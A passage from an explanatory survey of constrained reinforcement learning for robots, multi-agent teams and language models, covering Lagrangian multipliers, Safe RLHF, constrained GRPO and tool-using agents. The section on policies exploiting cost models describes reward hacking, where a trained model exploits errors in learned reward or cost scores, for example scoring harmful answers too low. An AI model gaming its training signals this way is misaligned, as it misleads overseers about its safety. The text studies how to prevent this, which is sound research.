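A simple statistical fit then converts severity into a margin, using one label per episode for whether anything unsafe happened. The weighted sum merges several hazards into one number, which can produce odd rankings. A robot that touches an obstacle while backing away in open space could score 5 + 5 = 10, while one that approaches a hidden obstacle without contact could score 5 + 4 + 2 = 11.

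Across five navigation and manipulation tasks, the method's safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. But it may be more vulnerable to a critic's mistakes. If the critic wrongly marks a dangerous state as safe, the policy trains there with no safety penalty, whereas a Lagrangian method would still apply one if its cost signal detected the danger.

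*SafeDojo* addresses another gap, SafeVLA's lack of a world model to predict an action's future costs. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) leaves the trained policies unchanged and screens their candidate actions before the robot acts. Its evaluation protocol has 160 episodes of picking up objects, 200 of finding them and 172 of fetching them for each method and policy. It records success, total cost, number of violations and episode length, which helps to expose a robot that stays safe by doing nothing. These samples are still small for rare accidents, since even 200 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

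### Ten agents and one limit

A team of ten agents, each choosing from five actions, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. An eleventh agent would raise this to almost 49 million. A table of joint actions therefore becomes impractical even for small teams, and the number of joint states grows in the same way.

A shared limit adds another difficulty, because whether one agent's behaviour is acceptable depends on what the others do. Suppose two robots share a collision cost that is 0.04 below its limit, and each plans a policy change that would raise the cost by 0.03. Either change alone would keep the cost within the limit, but both together would put it 0.02 over.

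In 2021, Gu and colleagues introduced Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), which extends CPO to teams. The agents update their policies one at a time within a trust region, and each update accounts for the changes made by earlier agents. In the example, the second robot would have only 0.01 left to use, so it would make a smaller change.

MACPO trains with a central critic that uses information about the whole team, so the critic's task becomes harder as the number of agents grows. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) reports that MACPO was tested with at most 8 agents. For three other constrained methods that allow agents to affect one another, it lists maximums between 5 and 20.

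Lagrangian methods also have less theoretical support when applied to teams of agents. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) note in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* that the best multiplier may not lead to the best feasible policy when each agent chooses its action separately.

The two-route example shows why. Suppose two robots carry a load together and must take the same route, with the same rewards, costs and limit as before. If they choose different routes, they earn nothing and incur a cost of 1. With a shared random signal, they can take the fast route together one time in three and earn 7.33 on average. Without it, robots that choose at random sometimes choose different routes, so their best option is to always take the slow one, for a reward of 6. The duality gap is 1.33, the same as for a single robot that cannot choose at random.

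### Splitting a team into pairs

Many interactions involve only a few agents at a time. A coordination graph connects agents whose actions affect one another and gives each connected group its own part of the reward and cost. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) treats every pair of agents as a connected group. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 joint actions, so the method compares 1,125 predictions at each step instead of one for each of the team's 9,765,625 joint actions.

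For each pair, one network output predicts the future reward and another predicts the future constraint signal, which is negative when the agents do harm. The score of a joint action is the first prediction plus λ times the second. In an example from the paper, action A has predictions of 10 and −5, and action B has 9 and −1. Without a multiplier the agents choose A, but with λ = 0.5 the scores are 7.5 and 8.5, so they choose B. A user can change λ after training because the two predictions are separate.

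The agents look for a combination of actions that suits every pair by exchanging messages about how good each action would be, given the others' best responses. The result is approximate when the pairs form loops, as they do when all agents are connected. All pairs share the same network, so the number of learned models doesn't grow with the team.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents that had to spread out to target positions under one kind of constraint. The five baselines, including a Lagrangian version of multi-agent PPO, had to be trained separately for each balance of reward and cost. A single model from the new method, with λ varied after training, gave better combinations of reward and safety than the baselines. This does not show that the method can meet a limit chosen in advance.

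The theory assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and that the total reward and cost are sums over pairs. A collision can therefore add a cost but can't move the other agent. Real robots knock each other off course, so the assumption is least accurate in the situations the constraint is meant to prevent.

### Agreeing on one multiplier

The consensus method can handle much larger teams, but it makes the stronger assumption that agents affect one another only through a single limit on the sum of their costs. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues give the example of buildings that control their own energy use but share the capacity of a power grid. Each building's policy is trained separately and takes the multiplier as an extra input, as in the single-agent method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. Identical buildings can share one policy.

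The agents then have to agree on the multiplier without a central controller. Suppose two buildings share a limit of 10 units, so each has a nominal share of 5. One uses 7 and the other 3, so their total exactly meets the limit. With separate multipliers and a step size of 0.1, the first building's multiplier rises by 0.2 even though the grid isn't overloaded, while the second's falls by up to 0.2. If the buildings start with the same positive multiplier and average their new values, the two changes cancel. Each building can then use more or less than its nominal share as long as the total is within the limit.

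In a large network, agents exchange multipliers only with their neighbours, so they need several rounds to agree on the values. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting constraint violation. The bound shrinks with more rounds of communication and a better-connected network.

The experiments had up to 1,000 agents and one shared limit. Without communication, the trained policies stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely. With communication, the same policies met both the capacity limit and the demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a central controller's. This is strong evidence that the agreement matters, since nothing else differed between the two cases.

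The training problem, however, is still the size of one building. The method would not work for traffic, where one car delays another, or for robots that share a workspace. The limit also applies to a long-run average, which suits an energy bill better than a cable that burns out after a short overload.

### Budgets held by different agents

In some systems, each agent has its own budget, but how much of it the agent uses also depends on other agents. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) studies a mobile phone network where each base station has an energy budget and each user has a budget for handovers (switches between stations). A handover happens only if the user requests a new station and that station accepts, so both decisions affect the user's budget. A network with 5 stations and 20 users would have 25 budgets.

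They compare two ways of setting the penalties. A Lagrangian method changes its multipliers after each episode. A Lyapunov method changes its penalties at every step with a virtual queue, a running count of overspending:

queue ← max( 0, queue + amount used − allowance for this step )

Suppose a station is allowed to be active for at most half of a 100-step episode. If it is active at every step, its queue grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 5 after ten steps. If the penalty is still too weak at that point, the station could stay active until step 50 and use up its whole budget. A converged Lagrangian multiplier sets the right penalty from the first step, but it takes many episodes to converge.

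The results fit this explanation. One queue-based method nearly reached its final performance after one training episode, but it sometimes restrained spending too late when budgets were tight. Rescaling the penalty removed much of the gap between the queue-based and Lagrangian methods. All user agents shared one policy and all station agents shared another, so adding agents didn't require more policy networks.

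In use, the software keeps the final system within its budgets by blocking any action that would exceed one. The two learned penalties only affect how well the agents spread their energy use and handovers over time. Blocking works because energy use and handovers are easy to count before an action takes effect. Blocking every action that might eventually lead to a collision would be much harder.

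### Learning a team's costs in a world model

CA-MAMBA, by Shmueli and Shperberg, doesn't assume that agents act on separate surroundings. It learns a world model for the team, in which each agent's model receives messages about what its teammates just did. The agents then train on imagined episodes, as in the single-agent world models described earlier. A single multiplier applies to the team's average cost and adjusts in response to costs measured in real episodes, not imagined ones.

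The researchers compared CA-MAMBA with two baselines, MACPO and the Lagrangian version of multi-agent PPO. They tested 24 combinations of task and cost limit in battles from the video game StarCraft, where losing a unit counts as a cost. With equal amounts of real experience, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both baselines in 23 combinations and won more often in 22. In the median case, the stronger baseline needed 10 to 20 times as much experience to match CA-MAMBA. On tasks where several agents jointly move one simulated robot under a speed limit, all three methods finished within the limit, and CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward.

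CA-MAMBA was much less successful at meeting the limits in StarCraft, where it met only 5 of the 12 limits above zero. No method met a limit of zero casualties. On one speed-limit task with a tight limit, the multiplier rose too slowly. A step size ten times larger fixed this but reduced the reward. In one StarCraft test with a very high multiplier, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

An average over the team can also hide which agents incur the cost. If one of five agents has a cost of 5 and the others have none, the team's average is 1, the same as if each agent had a cost of 1. A separate limit for each agent would prevent this, but Shmueli and Shperberg note that each limit would need its own multiplier.

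### Steps, dimensions, constraints and agents

A claim that a constrained method "scales" can refer to the number of simulated steps, the size of the state and action spaces, the number of constraints or the number of agents, and few studies increase all four.

| Work | What one agent handles | Limits | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | a walking robot with 12 joint controls | 11 | 1 |
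| Chane-Sane and colleagues | 12 joint controls and 143 ground-height readings | more than 60 | 1 |
| Tayal and Nambi | camera images and written instructions | 1 merged safety score | 1 |
| Coordination graphs | movement towards target positions | 1 | 10 |
| Consensus on a multiplier | one building's energy use | 1 | 1,000 |

The number of training steps mainly measures computing power. Training on 2 billion steps shows that a method can use a fast simulator, while CA-MAMBA has the advantage of needing fewer steps. For the other three numbers, the difficulty of a problem also depends on how its parts are related. Sixty overlapping limits may be easier to meet than three conflicting ones, and a thousand independent buildings may be easier to control than ten robots in a narrow corridor.

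None of these studies tests all four kinds of scale together, as a warehouse with 50 camera-guided robots would. Each robot would have its own limits on motor torque and contact force, the 1,225 pairs of robots would have to avoid collisions, and the whole fleet would share a limit on charging power. A designer could try using constrained training for each robot, a coordination graph for the pairs and a common multiplier for the power supply. But robots block one another's paths, so the independence assumptions behind the last two methods would fail. The three sets of penalties would also interact, since a robot that detours to avoid a collision uses more power.

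## What changes when the constrained policy is a language model?

Researchers train language models with the same multipliers and cost limits that they use for robots, but the difficulties are different. The space of possible texts is enormous, but training starts from a model that already writes fluently, so it only has to search a small part of that space. Harm is harder to measure than it is for robots, because the cost usually comes from another neural network that imitates human judgement. Most tests have used a single cost, even when it has to cover many kinds of harm.

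### Text generation as a CMDP

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities (*LamPO*, 2026), so an answer made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

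Language models usually receive reward and cost only at the end of a response. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets both scores to zero for every token except the last, which gets the scores for the whole response. A long response with one dangerous sentence therefore gets a single cost score, and the training algorithm has to determine which tokens were responsible.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. No table could store them, and sample bounds that grow with the number of states and actions are useless at this size. Text is easier than robotics in one respect, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. The model therefore has no transition probabilities to learn, and the only unknown is how people would judge the result.

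### Why training works in such a large space

Unlike a robot that starts untrained and falls over, a language model has already learned from a large body of text before reinforcement learning starts. Most of the 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers are gibberish that the model would almost never write, so training mainly shifts probability among sensible answers.

A divergence penalty usually keeps the model near its starting point. It subtracts β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give the best policy for a fixed multiplier λ:

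new probability ∝ reference probability × exp( (reward − λ × cost) / β )

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1. A has a reward of 1 and no cost, B has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and β is 1. With λ = 0, B's probability rises to 0.45. With λ = 1, the penalty cancels B's extra reward and its probability returns to 0.1. A third answer with a reward of 3, no cost and a reference probability of one in a trillion would have a probability of only a few in a trillion.

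The best policy in this formula changes smoothly with λ, so the divergence penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus in the two-route example. The penalty is common, but *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) removes it and relies on limiting the size of each update.

Some methods simplify the problem further by treating a whole answer as one action. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, defines the prompt as the state and the complete response as the action. Each episode then has one step, so prediction errors can't build up over a long horizon.

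### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to earn a high predicted reward. A single comparison mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply follows the instruction better than a refusal but is more harmful.

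Dai and colleagues separated the two judgements in 2023, in what they describe as the first combination of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Each round of their method has these steps:

1. Crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and terrorism. They label it safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
2. They rank answers to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness.
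3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.
4. The language model trains on reward minus λ times cost, with a divergence penalty, while the algorithm adjusts λ.

From the second round onwards, the researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, a practice known as red-teaming.

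Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

The multiplier update uses a logarithm:

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (average cost − limit)

This update keeps the multiplier λ above zero, but a low λ recovers slowly. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, a λ of 1 grows by about 8% per update, while a λ of 0.1 grows by only 0.8%.

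The starting model, Alpaca-7B, has seven billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds. In human ratings, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means raters would prefer its answers to the starting model's about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively. These gains reflect the whole procedure, including new data and red-teaming, so they don't measure the effect of the multiplier alone.

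The cost model doesn't show which kind of harm remains. If the evaluation prompts were spread evenly over the 14 categories, a model could answer about 34% of the prompts in one category harmfully, answer everything else safely, and still have an overall harmful response rate of 2.45%. As with any sum of hazards, one limit can't set a stricter standard for child abuse than for offensive language.

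### What an average over prompts allows

Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for help making a weapon, and answers to all other prompts have an average cost of −4. If the limit on average cost across all prompts is −3, the weapon answers could average up to 996. No cost model is likely to output a score that high, so the limit does not restrict those answers. If weapon requests made up 10% of the training prompts, their answers could average up to 6, and at 30%, up to −0.67. The mix of prompts therefore determines how strict the limit is, and red-teaming tightens it by adding dangerous prompts.

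A positive multiplier penalises every harmful answer, even those to rare prompts. But once the average cost is well below its limit, the multiplier falls, and a harmful answer with a high reward can become the best choice.

The scale of the cost model adds another problem, because very safe answers can offset dangerous ones in the average. The model is trained on safety labels, so a cost of C corresponds roughly to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−C)) that people would call the answer harmful. A cost of −3 corresponds to about 5%. But if half of the answers have a cost of −12 and half have a cost of 6, the average is also −3, even though the second half are almost certainly harmful.

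A cost of 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one avoids this, because the average cost is then the share of harmful answers. A 1% limit on that share would still let the model give a harmful answer to every weapon request in the example. A separate limit for weapon requests would prevent that, but the algorithm would seldom have data to enforce it, because only 12% of batches of 128 prompts would contain such a request unless the designer included more of them.

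Dai and colleagues planned to extend their method to more categories of preference, but later work has often kept the single cost. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) presents a dataset that again separates helpfulness from harmlessness, and trains one cost model. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the approach to images and labels harm as minor, moderate or severe, which could support a tighter limit on severe harm. It reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses one cost model, taken from the Safe RLHF project, to test its new algorithm on language models.

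*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises the separate objection that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even its limit on average cost.

### Constraints without a separate reward model

Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Du and colleagues train two models instead of three by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model's probabilities to fit human comparisons without a separate reward model. They first train a model on helpfulness comparisons. The difference between its probabilities and the reference model's measures how strongly the model favours each answer, and they use this in place of the reward. They then train a second model on harmlessness comparisons, using a training formula that includes the first model's preferences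 and a multiplier.

The experiments used one cost. In the simpler version, the multiplier λ was fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and training fitted on one graphics card. A second version started from the model with λ = 2, used an existing cost model to adjust the multiplier, and improved the results in less than an hour on four cards. Both versions beat all the other methods on a set of questions about common falsehoods, but the final Safe RLHF model did better on the Safe RLHF test prompts. The scores came from reward and cost models built for Safe RLHF, which may favour that project's own model.

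Du and colleagues also prove bounds on the lost reward and the excess cost. They assume that some model stays below the cost limit by some margin, which is reasonable because a model can refuse harmful requests. But the bounds grow with the number of prompts times the number of possible answers, so with 10⁴⁵⁰ answers they are too loose to be useful for a real language model. The guarantee is for a model drawn at random from the training run, as with many guarantees for Lagrangian methods.

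*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* also works from comparisons. It maximises one main objective while keeping each secondary objective above a minimum, so its formulation allows several constraints.

### Several reward models and several judges

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use constraints for a different purpose, which is to keep a language model from overoptimizing its reward models. Developers often combine scores from several reward models in a weighted sum, with each score measuring one quality of an answer. Each score may track real quality only up to a point. If longer answers are better up to 200 words, for example, a score that keeps rising with length will eventually reward padding. Moskovitz and colleagues set a target for each score at the point where it stops being useful, and replace the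 fixed weights in the sum with learned multipliers.

The method depends on finding those points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later tested it by training several models to maximise the reward with no divergence penalty, plotting their scores against those of a more trusted "gold" model, and using the most cautious of the turning points. The original experiments had several rule-based rewards, but this test had only one learned reward model, so it doesn't show how well the method balances several such models.

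Meta's method uses a set of judges instead of multipliers. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the judges, which may be simple programs or other language models, check each one. In mathematics, a judge checks whether the final answer is correct, and in ordinary chat, a judge checks that the model hasn't refused a harmless request. Training makes answers that pass every judge and have a high reward more likely. In some versions, it also makes answers that fail any judge and have a low reward less likely. A cap on the KL divergence keeps the model near its starting point.

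The target here is for every answer to pass every check. Merging all the judges into one verdict keeps that requirement but gives less information during training, because an answer that fails one judge gets the same verdict as one that fails all of them. If each judge independently passes 80% of answers, 33% of answers pass all the judges when there are five, and about 1% when there are 20. With 20 judges and eight answers per prompt, more than 90% of prompts would have no passing answer to learn from.

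Xu and colleagues tested the method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 model with five groups of tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, engagement, and safety. Each group had its own judges, reward model and settings. Compared with PPO, the method improved results by 12.5% on a benchmark of hard science and reasoning questions, 7.4% on general chat and 5% on a coding benchmark. PPO's coding results dropped sharply after a certain point in training, which they attribute to exploitation of the reward model. Part of the method's improvement over PPO may come from the separate reward models and settings rather than the judges.

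### Constraints with group-based training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has become a common way to train language models on tasks such as mathematics. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 become 1, −1, −1 and 1. It needs no critic, as *LambdaPO* (2026) notes, so it avoids the underestimation that affects cost critics in control tasks, though a learned cost model can still be wrong.

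*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious way to add costs, subtracting weighted costs from the reward and then standardising the total, distorts the multipliers. Each part's real weight becomes its multiplier times its standard deviation, divided by the total's standard deviation. Suppose the collision cost has a multiplier of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the reward has a multiplier of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The products are 0.06 and 0.20, so the reward counts more than three times as much as collisions, even though its multiplier is lower. Raising one multiplier also changes the total's standard deviation, and therefore the real weight of every other part.

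Their remedy is to standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them, though they acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. On grade-school mathematics problems, they rewarded short answers and set three constraints: a correct result, the right format and a valid whole number. The table gives the share of correct results.

| Model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, standardised separately |
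|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

With the largest model, combining first produced answers averaging 120 tokens, compared with 257 for the separate version. The shorter answers earned reward for brevity, but more of them were wrong, which the constraint was meant to prevent. PPO-Lagrangian matched the separate version at this model size but needs a critic.

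Comparing answers within a group gives no direct correction on a prompt that the model always answers harmfully. If all eight answers are harmful, they have the same cost, so none is worse than the group average, and the cost has no effect on that update, however high its multiplier. The model may still learn to refuse from similar prompts. Rare harms are also hard to correct, because most groups contain no harmful answer to learn from.

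### Agents that use tools

When a language model can search the web, run programs or order medical tests, the problem is closer to an ordinary CMDP, because the next state depends on the outside world as well as on the text, and harm can occur before the final answer.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies constrained GRPO to clinical agents. The method first blocks every action that isn't permitted in the current state, then uses multipliers for the remaining costs and standardises each cost separately.

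Other work on agents concerns resource use. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) plans the use of tools that cost money. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) gives a reward only if the whole episode stays within its budget, and applies this rule to shorten a model's reasoning. Episodes under budget can't offset episodes over it. But a model that always exceeds its budget never gets a reward, so training starts with a looser budget and gradually tightens it.

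*LCO* (2026) sets constraints by prompting instead of training. Before acting, the agent is prompted to look for risks in its task and write three to five specific safety rules, which it then adds to its objective. These rules can cover requirements the user forgot to mention. But they have no measured cost or limit, and the model may overlook the same dangers when writing the rules as it does when acting.

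### When the policy exploits the cost model

In robotics, a cost critic predicts costs that the simulator later computes correctly. When a learned cost model scores a language model's answers, the scores themselves can be wrong, and generating more answers won't reveal the errors. Finding them requires comparing the scores with new human judgements.

The single cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. If this cost model filtered the starting model's answers, 53% of which were harmful, and made mistakes equally often on safe and unsafe answers, about 16% of the answers that passed would still be harmful. According to human labels, only 2.45% of the trained model's answers were harmful. This suggests that the trained model didn't mainly learn to exploit the cost models' mistakes, perhaps because each round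 added new human labels and trained a new cost model.

The policy becomes more likely to exploit errors in a learned score as training continues. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that optimising a learned reward almost always raises the learned score, but raises the true one only up to a point. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation turns small errors into systematic exploitation as the policy moves away from the answers on which the score is reliable. For a cost model, the dangerous errors are those that score harmful answers too low.

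Xu and colleagues point out that the divergence penalty slows this process but doesn't correct the score. Another remedy is to train several models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give low scores to answers that the policy selects, while still fitting the human comparisons. A cost model could similarly be trained to give those answers higher costs, but the policy would probably also refuse more harmless requests.

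None of these remedies helps if the human labels are wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that people may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Every crowdworker might label a reassuring but false medical claim as safe, and a cost model that fit those labels perfectly would reproduce the mistake.

### The case for one combined score

One combined score is simpler and needs less memory. It also has the same best policy as the constrained problem if training includes a divergence penalty and the fixed weight equals the right multiplier. Du and colleagues used fixed multipliers, which are ordinary penalty weights, and these outperformed most of the constrained methods in the comparison.

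The main argument for limits is also weaker when a learned model supplies the cost. Anyone can check whether a policy stays within a limit of 25 unsafe steps, but a limit of −3 on a cost model's output has no clear meaning outside that model. A rule-based score can be easier to inspect, and in mathematics a program can check the result.

Experiments give more support to learned multipliers. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, though a finer search might have closed the gap. Xu and colleagues object that a single weighting can't suit every prompt, since a 90% weight on helpfulness may work well for harmless questions and badly for dangerous ones. A learned multiplier has the same weakness if it is shared across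 all prompts.

Girgis and colleagues made a more direct comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from images and text. The overall score combines progress, comfort and safety checks, and is zero if the car fails any safety check.

| Training signal | Score in real scenes | Score in synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None, before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score itself | 0.612 | 0.381 |
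| GRPO with hand-tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO with three limits, standardised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with the same limits | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training directly on the overall score made the model worse. Girgis and colleagues explain that one failed check reduces the score to zero, so the model gets no credit for partial improvement. However, they tried only two sets of fixed weights, and their own method did not meet all its limits. The target was a 99% pass rate on each check, but in real scenes the car avoided causing a collision 95.7% of the time and stayed in the drivable area 92.8%.

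Published accounts suggest that at least some large developers have trained on one combined score. Girgis and colleagues describe Anthropic's Constitutional AI as balancing helpfulness and harmlessness in a way that usually reduces to one reward. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of weights that people have to adjust by hand. Both are second-hand descriptions of work from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about current practice. In its work on judges, Meta tested constrained training on a 70-billion-parameter model, but this doesn't show that it uses the method in its products.
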